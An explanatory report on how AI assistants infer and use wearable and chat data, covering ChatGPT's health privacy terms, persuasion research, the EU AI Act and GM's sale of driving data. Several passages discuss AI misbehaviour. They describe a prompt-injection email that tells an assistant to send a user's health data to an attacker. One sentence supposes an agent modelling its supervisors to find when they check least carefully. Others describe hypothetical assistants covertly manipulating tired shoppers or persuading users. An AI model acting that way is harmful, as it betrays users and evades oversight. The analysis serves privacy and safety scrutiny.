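In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own chat histories, and the participants rated 215 inferences. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and people reported more interest than distress. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that were both surprising and intrusive. For 23 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate, participants saw no good reason for the system to have that information.

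Comfort depended heavily on who received the inference, averaging 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about how much people mind, since the PRIVA-SEE participants were asked to imagine sharing with a social media company. But Monteiro and colleagues' participants were mostly daily users who had already decided to trust ChatGPT with their conversations. They also recognised the text behind each inference, and might have been more surprised by a conclusion drawn from their pulse.

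Participants wanted to correct some inferences and stop others from being passed on, but they could not do either with inferences they had never seen.

### What OpenAI promises about connected data

ChatGPT is one of the consumer assistants that accept wearable data. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, users in the United States can connect medical records, Apple Health or Android's Health Connect. Apple Health and Health Connect collect data from many other devices, including Garmin watches and Oura rings. ChatGPT can receive information on sleep, activity and vital signs, but some of the manufacturers' own scores do not transfer. Apple's behaviour model inferred smoking and pregnancy from little more than summaries of this kind, although nothing suggests that OpenAI runs such a model.

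OpenAI changed its terms twice within a year. In January 2026, it announced a dedicated space for health questions (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*). In an early help page, *What is ChatGPT Health*, it promised to keep the space's chats and memories separate from the rest of ChatGPT. In July, it opened the service to the wider US public. It also let ChatGPT use the data in any conversation, because over 70% of testers' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The current terms are in OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026.

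| | January 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT uses the data | Separate health space | Any conversation, with permission | Any conversation, and unprompted updates |
| Training on the connected data | No | No | No |
| Training on conversations that use the data | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Possible, depending on the user's settings |
| Memories from health conversations | Stay in the health space | Can shape other chats | Can shape other chats |

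The November notice still rules out training on the synced data themselves. But OpenAI may now train on conversations that refer to the data, and on "content derived from" them, unless the user's settings prevent it. Such content includes inferences, so if ChatGPT tells a user that her sleep has worsened since she changed jobs, OpenAI may train on that sentence, though not on her sleep records.

The promise about advertising has become narrower too. In July it covered the connected data and the conversations that use them, but the November notice mentions only the synced data. The notice no longer rules out using health conversations to target advertisements, though this does not show that OpenAI does so.

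Default settings matter because many people never change them. In July, ChatGPT asked before using connected data unless the user chose otherwise. It now follows the user's general setting for plugins. The default, "Allow low-risk actions", appears to let ChatGPT read the data without asking each time. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, which reviewed an earlier ChatGPT agent, noted that the setting allowing training on conversations was on by default for ordinary accounts. The campaign group argued that users should have to opt in.

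When a user disconnects a watch, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already written about the user stays in the chat history until the user deletes those conversations. OpenAI can also create memories from conversations about the data, though not directly from the synced data. Someone who wants to remove an inference may have to disconnect the source, delete the chats and check the memories.

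Conversations could also give the makers of sensor models the labelled data they most lack. A user who mentions that he has started taking antidepressants has labelled his own watch data. A company with both the conversations and the sensor data could build a predictor without running a survey, though OpenAI's promise not to train its foundation models on synced data limits how it could use them.

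US law provides only limited protection. The service is not meant for organisations covered by HIPAA, and OpenAI does not offer the contract that they would need. OpenAI's notice acknowledges that some of the information may fall under consumer health privacy laws in Washington and Nevada. When the product first appeared, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology stressed the lack of regulatory oversight of how such data are used, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?*

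### Microphones, cameras and other people

The account holder controls all these settings, but the data often concern other people, such as a sister whose illness appears in the user's calendar. Those people have no settings page where they can object. OpenAI's notice lists family health history among the information the company collects. In the PRIVA-SEE study, about 10% of the inferences concerned a family member or relationship, and another 24% concerned "the user or someone close to them".

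Wearables that record sound or video all day greatly increase the number of people affected. A pendant that listens continuously captures both sides of every conversation, and an assistant can turn the other side into notes about a colleague's divorce or a friend's symptoms. Refusing to buy such a device offers little protection once they become common. Suppose one person in a hundred wears one, and someone comes within earshot of 100 people a day. If the wearers are spread evenly, the chance of meeting at least one is

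1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

per day.

Wearable cameras can also reveal information about the people wearing them. In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 10,000 first-person video clips, in which the wearer's face is normally out of view. General-purpose AI models could recover attributes such as the wearer's gender, race and identity, and the scene, with 70% to 80% accuracy. Some of this can be inferred from the wearer's hands. The accuracy is less striking for gender and race because the models had only two and three categories to choose from, and identifying someone meant finding another clip of them in a fixed collection. Li and colleagues also showed that an attacker can guess demographics more accurately by finding footage of the wearer from another camera.

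Engineers have developed ways to protect bystanders, such as blurring faces or switching the camera off in sensitive places. These protections run on the wearer's device or on the finished recording, so bystanders have to trust a stranger to use them. Blurring someone's face also doesn't disguise their voice or the way they walk.

### Inferences that nobody wrote down

ChatGPT users can read and delete its stored memories. But Monteiro and colleagues distinguish these memories, which are facts extracted from what a user has typed, from conclusions that go beyond those facts. A model can draw a conclusion while composing an answer without storing it. Radway and colleagues cite research in which language models formed hypotheses about a user's characteristics during a conversation and, as a result, treated users with the same goal differently. Such a hypothesis may exist only as a pattern of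 numbers inside the model while it is running. In that case, the user never sees it, and the operator has no record of it to provide if someone asks for a copy of their data.

An embedding can hold undeclared information for much longer. A company that stores embeddings like SensorFM's could truthfully say it has no record of its customers' weight, even though anyone with the right formula could estimate their weight from the embeddings.

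An auditor can look for such information as a company would, by fitting a predictor to volunteers' embeddings. If the predictor also works on other people, the trait can be inferred from the embedding, though the assistant may not have used it. To test whether it does, the auditor could give the assistant pairs of records that differ only in, say, a sleep pattern typical of depression, and compare its answers over many attempts. If the answers recommended different products or were more cautious about money, the pattern must have influenced them.

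Both tests require the auditor to think of the trait first. An assistant that responds to signs of pregnancy would pass an audit that looked only for depression. Asking the model to explain its output is easier but less reliable. PRIVA-SEE showed participants an explanation of each inference, but the model wrote the explanation and may have left out the information that actually led to the inference.

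An agent could in principle also model the people who supervise it, for instance to learn when they check its work least carefully. There is little evidence for this, and neither Google's experiment nor PRIVA-SEE tested it.

### Private processing and what an agent passes on

Keeping data away from the provider would prevent many of these problems. A model small enough to run on a phone can process pulse and calendar data without sending it anywhere. Larger models need a data centre, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, is meant to offer similar protection there. The phone encrypts a request and sends it to a dedicated server, which computes the answer and erases the data. Apple designed the system so that even its own staff cannot read the request.

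This is a good defence against a provider that wants to look at its users' data, but the assistant still has to share some information outside the private system to book a class, order a meal or arrange a visit. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to find an exercise class. It has inferred from her watch and her messages that she is pregnant and has high blood pressure, so it searches for gentle evening classes near her home for pregnant women with hypertension. The search company now has the inference in plain words, although no pulse readings have left the private system. If the same company designed the assistant, it also decided how much detail to put in the query.

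Data can also leave in a more ordinary way, because Apple lets its devices pass requests to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations*, if users link their accounts, those exchanges appear in their ChatGPT history, and OpenAI may use them to improve its services, depending on the users' choices.

Strangers can exploit the same opening through prompt injection. For example, an attacker can send an email with hidden instructions that tell the assistant reading it to send the user's health data to the attacker. A private server would process those instructions like any others. OpenAI has added checks that compare any sharing of health information through another plugin with the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. The company tests these checks with simulated attacks but does not give a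 failure rate on its help page.

Private processing is still worth having. A provider that never receives years of pulse data cannot train on it, lose it in a breach or hand it over, and a search query reveals far less than the full record. The assistant could reveal even less by requesting a list of every evening exercise class in the city and choosing among them on the phone, so that the search company learns only that someone wants to exercise. That won't work for every task, since a clinic needs to know why a patient is coming.

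But the protection makes oversight harder. If the operator cannot read what its model concludes about users, it cannot check whether the model treats people with signs of depression differently, and a regulator has no records to demand. An auditor could still test the software on volunteers or invented records. The phone could also keep a log of everything the assistant sends out, for the user to inspect. The log would show the search for a pregnancy class, but not an inference that only changed the advice she received.

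## Using sensor inferences to influence people

An inference that changes an assistant's advice may also change what its user does. The assistant could sense the user's state, choose a message and when to deliver it, observe the reaction, and adjust, repeating these steps in a loop. A running coach that eases off when a runner's pulse climbs too high uses such a loop, as would sales software that changes the subject when a customer's attention drifts.

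Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who pioneered augmented reality, considers loops of the second kind a new form of manipulation. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) compares them to a thermostat. A sponsor sets the target, such as getting someone who wears smart glasses to buy a certain car. The sensors act as the thermometer, and a generative AI model acts as the heating control. In his example, the glasses add a simulated couple to the next table in a café. The couple chat about their new car while the glasses track the wearer's gaze, pupils and breathing. If the wearer shows interest when the couple mention the engine, they go on to talk about performance.

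Rosenberg's argument has four main premises. Devices will read people's emotions in real time, while people can't read the AI's because its expressions are fabricated. The AI will know each user's tastes and history, and learn which tactics work on them. It will have more information and sales skill than any human. Finally, Rosenberg writes in VentureBeat that users will trust a voice that usually helps them and may not notice when it starts working for a sponsor. He concludes that this could become the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed, and that regulators should ban AI agents from using real-time loops to optimise their persuasive effect.

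### Help, persuasion and manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, often while hiding the influencer's intentions, so the loop alone is not manipulation. Persuasion can work through reasons that a person can consciously weigh. Help differs from both because it serves the person's own goal, as when someone installs an app to nudge them to walk more.

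In another essay, Rosenberg (2026) makes a similar distinction. He would let an AI use such loops only in medicine, health and education, and only if the user opts in and has explicitly requested the goal.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) examines manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. For example, a model trained to increase sales could learn that people buy more when they are tired, even if no one designed it to look for tiredness.

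### Does the moment matter?

The best evidence on timing comes from apps that encourage people to exercise. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) tested one called HeartSteps on 44 adults for six weeks. Up to five times a day, at times the users had chosen, the app randomly decided whether to send a suggestion, and the researchers counted steps over the next 30 minutes. As *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* explains, the app used sensor data to tailor the suggestions and to withhold them when someone was already walking.

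On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the usual 253, a gain of 14% that narrowly missed statistical significance. At the start of the study, it had added 167 steps, or 66%. If the effect shrank at a steady rate over the six weeks, these figures imply that it halved about every six days. Suggestions to take a walk worked better than average, adding 271 steps at first and 59 overall, but their effect faded just as fast. Suggestions to sit less had no detectable effect.

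HeartSteps compared a prompt with no prompt, so it can't show whether a moment chosen by sensors works better than any other. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of apps that adapt to the user's current state. Only four randomised trials reported enough data to combine, and their pooled result was a gain of 534 steps a day (95% confidence interval −79 to 1,147). The apps looked better against usual care than against simpler apps. In one trial, people with an adaptive app walked 202 fewer steps a day than people with a plain step counter, though that difference could be due to chance.

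Two studies in the review came closer to isolating the effect of timing. In a small Dutch trial, an app that adapted its reminders did not produce significantly more exercise than one that sent them at random times. In Qatar, office workers broke up their sitting 53% of the time with context-aware messages and 20% of the time with fixed ones, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the groups. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, a trial of texts to heart patients, found that tailoring the texts to the time of day or the day of the week made no significant difference among Apple Watch users.

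These results only partly carry over to advertising. Going for a walk takes effort every time, whereas a purchase can take one tap, and a seller may need to succeed only once. On the other hand, HeartSteps users wanted to walk more, so the app didn't have to overcome any resistance.

A vulnerable moment may also be a poor time to send a message. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* distinguishes vulnerability from receptivity, a person's readiness to engage with a prompt and act on it. The system it describes may have detected distress when participants saw no reason to seek support. An advertiser would want to reach people when they are receptive, which sensors may not reveal.

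Suppose people are receptive 20% of the time, and that an advertisement works on 6% of them then and on 2% otherwise. Random timing gives a success rate of

0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.8%

and perfect timing gives 6%. If a sensor detects receptive moments with 70% sensitivity and 65% specificity, one third of the moments it flags are really receptive, so the success rate is

⅓ × 6% + ⅔ × 2% ≈ 3.3%.

The sensor provides about a sixth of the possible gain. Since models infer mood so poorly, this is probably more realistic than Rosenberg's thermostat, which has an accurate thermometer. But an advertiser with a million customers would still make about 5,000 extra sales from each round of messages.

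### Does it help to know the person?

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Americans debated a randomly assigned topic online for ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

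The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 participants and found that GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds than a human debater of increasing an opponent's agreement. That figure combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the facts, though it is often taken as the effect of personal data alone. In the earlier version, with 820 participants, GPT-4's odds were 82% higher than a human's with the facts and 21% higher without them, and the 21% could have been chance. Dividing the two (1.82/1.21) suggests that the facts alone raised the odds by about half. With only 150 debates in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than doubling the odds.

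*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much personal data helps language models persuade people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and some had also been trained with nine facts such as age and party. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than one point. A simple instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

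Both results can be correct, because one study compared a personalised model with people and the other compared it with the same kind of model without the data. The format may also matter, because a model given its opponent's age and politics can choose a suitable argument from the start of a short, staged debate, whereas in an open conversation people reveal much of this themselves. But the effect sizes are hard to reconcile. Odds that are 50% higher correspond to about a fifth of a standard deviation, while 0.43 points is less than a fiftieth if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. The larger study is the better guide to the size of the effect, and Salvi and colleagues' result is uncertain enough to be compatible with it.

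Rosenberg's premise about superior information has much stronger support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against elite debaters, including four world champions. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from how much information they can supply, which doesn't depend on sensor data.

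Most of this research concerns opinions, and its findings may not hold for purchases. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the approaches that changed attitudes most differed from those that changed behaviour most, and information changed only attitudes.

These experiments also didn't give a model months to learn what works on one person. If one tactic leads to a purchase 6% of the time and another 2%, a conventional test would need about 370 messages of each kind to tell them apart reliably. At one message a day, that would take two years for a single user, though a company with millions of users could learn in a day what works on people in general. A system that measured bodily signals would get feedback much faster, because every sentence produces some reaction. But it could learn to produce reactions, such as wider pupils, that don't lead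 to sales.

### One experiment with live bodily signals

Only one small experiment has directly tested Rosenberg's central claim, that reading the body during a conversation makes an AI more persuasive. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people each had four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot through a virtual reality headset. The chatbot always argued against an opinion the participant held. In two of the conversations, it received the participant's average resting heart rate and pupil size, and how much both had varied during each turn. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

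While the sensing was hidden, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four of each participant's conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without. These counts exclude three conversations in which the participant started out neutral. These are large differences for such a small study.

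The signals may not explain the effect, however. When the chatbot had them, it also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt. In those conversations it made more statements, and 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% in conversations without the signals. A more assertive chatbot might be more persuasive even without the signals.

In a pilot test, judges noticed adaptation to emotion in almost all replies when the model had both signals and instructions, in 15% with instructions alone and in 3% with signals alone. So the model needed both to adapt reliably, but the signals may not have had to come from the person it was talking to. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate. If it persuaded just as well, its persuasiveness would not depend on the person's own signals.

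After participants learned about the sensing, the advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, an advantage that could be due to chance. Participants always learned about the sensing in the second half of the session, so fatigue or familiarity may have contributed. The shift in opinions did not clearly shrink. One participant knew the chatbot was using the signals but could not tell how.

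### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Persuasion also has an advantage in the laboratory, where the conversation is certain to take place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For some of them, the assistant covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

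The main obstacle was a lack of openings to raise the subject. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and never with four in ten participants. Yet participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, and were no more persuaded. Participants were slightly more likely than the control group to say the assistant seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

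Even a restrained hidden campaign aroused some suspicion, which weakens Rosenberg's fourth premise. But the assistant did not adapt to people's reactions. A sponsor selling shoes also has an easier task than one promoting a policy, because users bring up shoes on their own.

Disclosure may offer some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain in July 2026, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive.

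### Advertisers and vulnerable moments

The best-known allegation that a company offered to help advertisers reach people at weak moments involves posts and photos, not sensors. In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook executives told an advertiser that the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It said the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements.

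In April 2025, the former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had shared such information with advertisers, for instance when a teenage girl deleted a selfie. The company, now Meta, described her testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". The leaked document shows that Facebook saw commercial value in teenagers' moods, but not that any advertiser used them or that doing so would have increased sales.

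Nothing comparable is publicly known about heart rate or sleep data. But companies' promises are a weak safeguard because companies can change them, as OpenAI did when it narrowed its promise about health data and advertising.

### What the AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act contains two bans that could cover a sales loop. Article 5(1)(a) concerns AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Someone invoking it would have to prove that

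- the system used such a technique;
- its aim or effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- it led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- it caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban covers both open and hidden techniques, but only when they materially distort behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

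The Act's preamble makes the bans somewhat easier to apply. A company need not have intended the harm, and small harms that accumulate can count. But the preamble also says that common and legitimate advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves if they comply with the law.

The second ban doesn't cover most states that a watch might detect in its wearer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, temporary circumstances such as unemployment can count as a social or economic situation, but loneliness, which anyone may experience, does not. A bad night's sleep presumably doesn't count either, unless it results from a disability. A case about tired customers would therefore have to rely on the first ban.

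### A shopper who slept badly

Suppose a shopping assistant has data from a woman's watch showing that she slept for four hours. At eight in the morning, she asks it to find her a coffee machine.

If a user has asked her AI assistant to warn her before she spends more than $100 after a bad night's sleep, and it now suggests waiting until tomorrow to make such a purchase, it is helping her. It uses her sleep data to change her behaviour, but it follows a rule she set, and she can overrule it.

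The assistant is using persuasion if it shows her several machines, labels one as sponsored, and recommends it because its timer would let her stay in bed longer. The seller wants her money, but she knows the seller is paying for the recommendation and can judge whether the timer is worth having.

Now suppose the assistant has learned that she compares fewer products when she is tired. On such mornings, it shows her only the sponsored machine, at $240, and leaves out a similar one at $200, without mentioning her sleep. This is manipulation, because the assistant exploits her tiredness for someone else's benefit and hides this from her. It could describe the timer in the same words as in the honest version, so a screenshot would not show whether it had manipulated her. An investigator would need to know what goal the company had set and whether the assistant would have made a different offer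 if she had slept well.

An auditor could test the second point by sending the same request with different sleep records. Proving that the offer changed her decision is harder. Suppose the company's tests show that 6% of tired customers buy when the assistant uses the tactic and 4% buy when it does not. Then the tactic caused a third of the purchases made when it was used, but nobody can tell which ones, and any given buyer would probably have bought anyway. The ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, so these figures could help a regulator more than any single customer.

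The remaining requirement is significant harm. Overpaying by $40 once is hardly significant, but doing so on forty purchases a year adds up to $1,600, which might be significant for someone on a low income. EU consumer law may be easier to use, because its ban on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm.

A regulator enforcing Rosenberg's proposed ban would have to show only that the company ran a loop to optimise persuasion for a purpose the customer had not requested. It would not have to prove cause or harm. But online shops already adjust their offers to what customers click on, so legislators would have to decide whether to ban that too or only loops that use bodily signals. The evidence for treating bodily signals differently currently comes from 24 people in virtual reality headsets.

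## Device makers and carmakers as holders of the data

A company can profit from sensor data by selling it to buyers who want to judge the people it describes, without trying to influence anyone itself. General Motors (GM) sold its customers' driving records in this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, investigated, and its *Complaint* of January 2026 describes the business in detail. GM settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

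By 2018, software in GM's cars was reporting the time and the car's position, speed and direction every three seconds once the driver switched on the ignition. GM first ran this software on about 500,000 cars and later on about nine million, as a contract with one buyer required. It licensed the records to Wejo, a British data company, and later to the American firm Jacobs. Both passed them on to other companies for purposes such as road planning, outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops. One car's records were detailed enough to show it circling a hospital's parking garage.

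A second program ran in the cars of people who had enrolled in a feature called Smart Driver. It logged hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 miles per hour and whether the driver wore a seat belt. GM sold these records, with the customers' names and addresses, to Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions. Both are consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for businesses such as insurers and lenders. Their reports typically covered six months of driving, and insurers used them to refuse or cancel policies and to raise premiums.

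According to *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), both agencies bought the data to develop a driver rating that insurers could use to set prices. GM supplied the driving events, and others inferred from them which drivers were risky. That inference can easily be wrong about an individual. A driver may brake hard because they follow too closely or because a child ran into the road, and may drive late at night because they work a night shift.

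Many drivers found out from a letter, because US credit reporting law requires insurers to tell customers when they use such a report against them. Companies don't have to send one when they use location data to choose an advertisement or a price. California's attorney general said it was unclear whether other companies had used GM's location data to predict what people would pay, according to Kiowa County Press' *GM just paid a record penalty for breaking California privacy law*.

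The data were cheap. GM reportedly earned about $20 million nationwide from the two agencies, and Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers whose data GM sold at nearly 10.3 million. If the two figures describe roughly the same sales, GM received about $2 per driver. It later agreed to pay $220 million to a coalition of 36 attorneys general and $12.75 million to California, more than eleven times what it had earned from the two agencies. (Its income from licensing location records is not included in the $20 million.)

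### What drivers had been told

GM presented Smart Driver as a way for customers to assess their own driving, with badges and "streaks" for good habits. Most people enrolled at the dealership, on a series of screens. On one screen, customers gave a single yes or no to both Smart Driver and maintenance alerts, such as warnings of low tyre pressure. GM did not mention on that screen that it would sell the data. The summary on the next screen listed the alerts but not Smart Driver.

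GM's privacy policy stated that the company did not sell driving or location data, according to the California Attorney General's Office. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports the states' allegation that dealership employees received bonuses for enrolling customers. The states also allege that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that they were not enrolled. GM later removed them from the programme without telling them about the mistake, and did not retrieve the data it had already sold. GM replied that it ended Smart Driver in 2024 and has since strengthened its privacy practices. A separate lawsuit by Texas was still open in October 2026.

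The company sold Californians' data along with everyone else's, but the investigation found no effect on their premiums, probably because state law prohibits insurers from using driving data to set rates. The law protected people after consent had failed and their data had already been sold, which is a strong argument for restricting how such data can be used.

### Does the FTC's order cover inferences?

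The FTC finalized its *Decision and Order* on GM on 13 January 2026. For five years, GM may not disclose "covered driver data" to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, with some exceptions, it must get consent before it collects, uses or discloses such data. It must get separate consent for each unrelated service. The request must state the purposes and recipients of the data separately from the privacy policy, and GM may not make the car work worse for people who refuse unless the feature technically needs the data. Customers can also ask for a copy of their data, have it deleted, and switch off location tracking if the car has the necessary technology.

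Two industry associations objected that the five-year ban would harm consumers and competition in insurance. The FTC (2026) replied that drivers can still send data directly to their own insurer to earn a discount. Once the ban ends in January 2031, GM may supply data to the agencies again if drivers consent.

The order covers only some inferences. Its definition of covered driver data includes data "generated algorithmically" only if the result is a precise location or appears on a list of events, such as hard braking, late-night driving or the choice of radio station. The list does not include a driver rating, such as 62 out of 100, or a prediction that the driver is pregnant or about to change jobs. If GM calculated a rating itself and sold that instead of the events, the wording of the five-year ban would not clearly prohibit the sale.

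Other parts of the order would make this difficult. GM would normally need the driver's consent to calculate the rating, because the calculation uses covered data. It needs no consent for research or product development, provided that it does not use the data for marketing and shares only de-identified data with outsiders. GM could therefore develop a rating model without drivers' consent, but selling ratings of named drivers would go beyond that exception. The FTC might also argue that selling a rating evades the ban.

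The deletion rules have a similar gap. GM must delete old data for which it has no consent, but may keep what it needs for research and product development. The order does not require it to delete models or scores derived from the data. The FTC has gone further in other cases, as in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face recognition models trained on its users' pictures. GM must also ask the companies that bought the data to delete it. It may not share more data with them until they confirm that they have received the request, but they need not confirm that they have complied.

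### Ten makers of wearables

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, compared ten companies that make popular smart watches, rings and bands. Klosowski (2026), in *Most Smart Watches, Rings, and Bands Lack Basic Transparency Reports*, checked whether each company publishes counts of government requests for data, promises to tell users about such requests, and encrypts stored data so that the company itself cannot read it.

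| Maker | Publishes transparency reports | Promises to notify users | Cannot read stored health data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the Health app |
| Google (including Fitbit) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oura | No, but considering it | Yes, since June 2026 | No |
| Whoop | No | Yes | No |
| Suunto | No, but open to it | No public promise found | No |
| Amazfit, Coros, Garmin, Hume, Polar | No | No public promise found | No |

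The review relied on published policies and emails to the companies, most of which did not reply. A company that has not publicly promised to notify its users might still do so, but they cannot count on it.

The last column matters most for inference, because a company cannot run a new model on records it cannot read. Apple's own security documentation confirms EFF's finding, listing health data as end-to-end encrypted in iCloud by default, so only the user's devices hold the keys. Software on the watch or phone can still draw inferences, but nobody can use the stored copies to test a new predictor on millions of customers. The protection ends when a user shares the data with another app. Some Garmin and Polar watches can work without sending data to the cloud, though with fewer functions.

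Encryption has not kept Apple from doing research, because it could train its behaviour model on records that volunteers had sent in.

EFF warns that many makers share data for marketing or to influence insurance rates, or use it to train AI, but EFF does not say which makers do what or rate how far each one limits sharing. Notebookcheck reports a broader study in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, which scored 17 makers on 24 criteria, including clear policies and users' control over their data. Google had the lowest risk score at 33, followed by Apple at 35, and the worst maker scored 60. Google can thus do best on published policies and still be able to read everything its users store, an ability that encryption would limit.

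Google says it does not sell user data and that it shares health metrics for research only with permission (Bonnett, 2026, *Is Your Fitbit Air Health Data Secure?*). But users who link another app or an employer's wellness portal may allow that service to keep its own copy of the data under its own policy. That copy remains if Google later deletes its own.

### When Google bought Fitbit

A customer who trusts a device maker cannot know who will own the company later. Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in 2021. According to heise online's *Google postpones Google account requirement for Fitbit users again*, owners of older devices had until 19 May 2026 to move to a Google account, a deadline Google had postponed twice. Customers who had chosen Fitbit partly to avoid Google therefore had to accept the new owner or give up the service.

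The European Commission (2020) approved Google's purchase of Fitbit on the condition that Google would not use health and wellness data from Fitbits and other wrist-worn devices for its advertising business. The ban covers sensor readings, GPS and anything users type in. Google must store this data separately from the data it uses for advertising. It must also let users decide whether services such as Search, Maps and YouTube may use their data (Linklaters, *Google closes its acquisition of Fitbit following European Commission conditional clearance*). The advertising condition lasts ten years, until about 2031, and the Commission can extend it by up to ten more. Fortune's *EU approves Google's bid to buy Fitbit* (2020) quotes Google's "entrenched" position as the reason for a possible extension.

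The condition protects only users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). People elsewhere depend on Google's promise in *An update on Fitbit*, which has no regional limit, not to use Fitbit health data for its ads. Google repeated the promise in *A new era for your wellness* in 2026, when it renamed the Fitbit app Google Health. If Google secretly broke the promise in the United States, the FTC could treat that as deception. But Google could announce a new policy for future data without a regulator's approval.

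The Commission's summary does not mention inferred traits. If Google calculated a SensorFM score to target an advertisement, it would be using the sensor data for advertising, so the ban should apply. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a score that Google calculated for health coaching and later wanted to reuse for ads. The score would still derive from protected data, but Google could argue that it is neither a sensor reading nor something the user typed in. Storing the data separately would be of little use if Google could move the scores elsewhere.

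Google said its purchase of Fitbit was "about devices, not data". Five years after closing the deal, it published SensorFM, a model it had trained on wearers' data. The wearers had agreed to the use of their data for research and product development, and there is no evidence that Google used their health data for ads. The European Commission's main conditions for the deal concerned advertising. It had dismissed the concern that combining the two companies' databases would let Google shut out rivals in digital healthcare. SensorFM makes that concern more plausible, although a much smaller rival could train a model nearly as good.

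### Laws on inferred facts

HIPAA applies to US healthcare providers, health insurers, and companies that handle data for them. It usually doesn't apply when someone buys a watch and sends the readings to its maker, so it can protect a heart rate reading in a hospital's files but not the same reading in an app. The FTC can still act against deceptive or unfair practices, as it did with GM, and its breach notification rule covers many health apps. But it is harder for the FTC to pursue a company that openly describes an unwelcome practice than one that hides it.

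Washington State's My Health My Data Act, whose main provisions took effect in March 2024, goes much further. It covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning, and it defines "collect" to include "infer". A company therefore needs consent to infer a health condition, unless the inference is necessary for a service the customer requested. The state's attorney general gives the example of a shop that uses purchases of ordinary toiletries to assign customers a pregnancy score, which is health data even though the purchases are not. Residents can sue companies directly, and the first such suit, against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data from other companies' apps. Nevada has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it.

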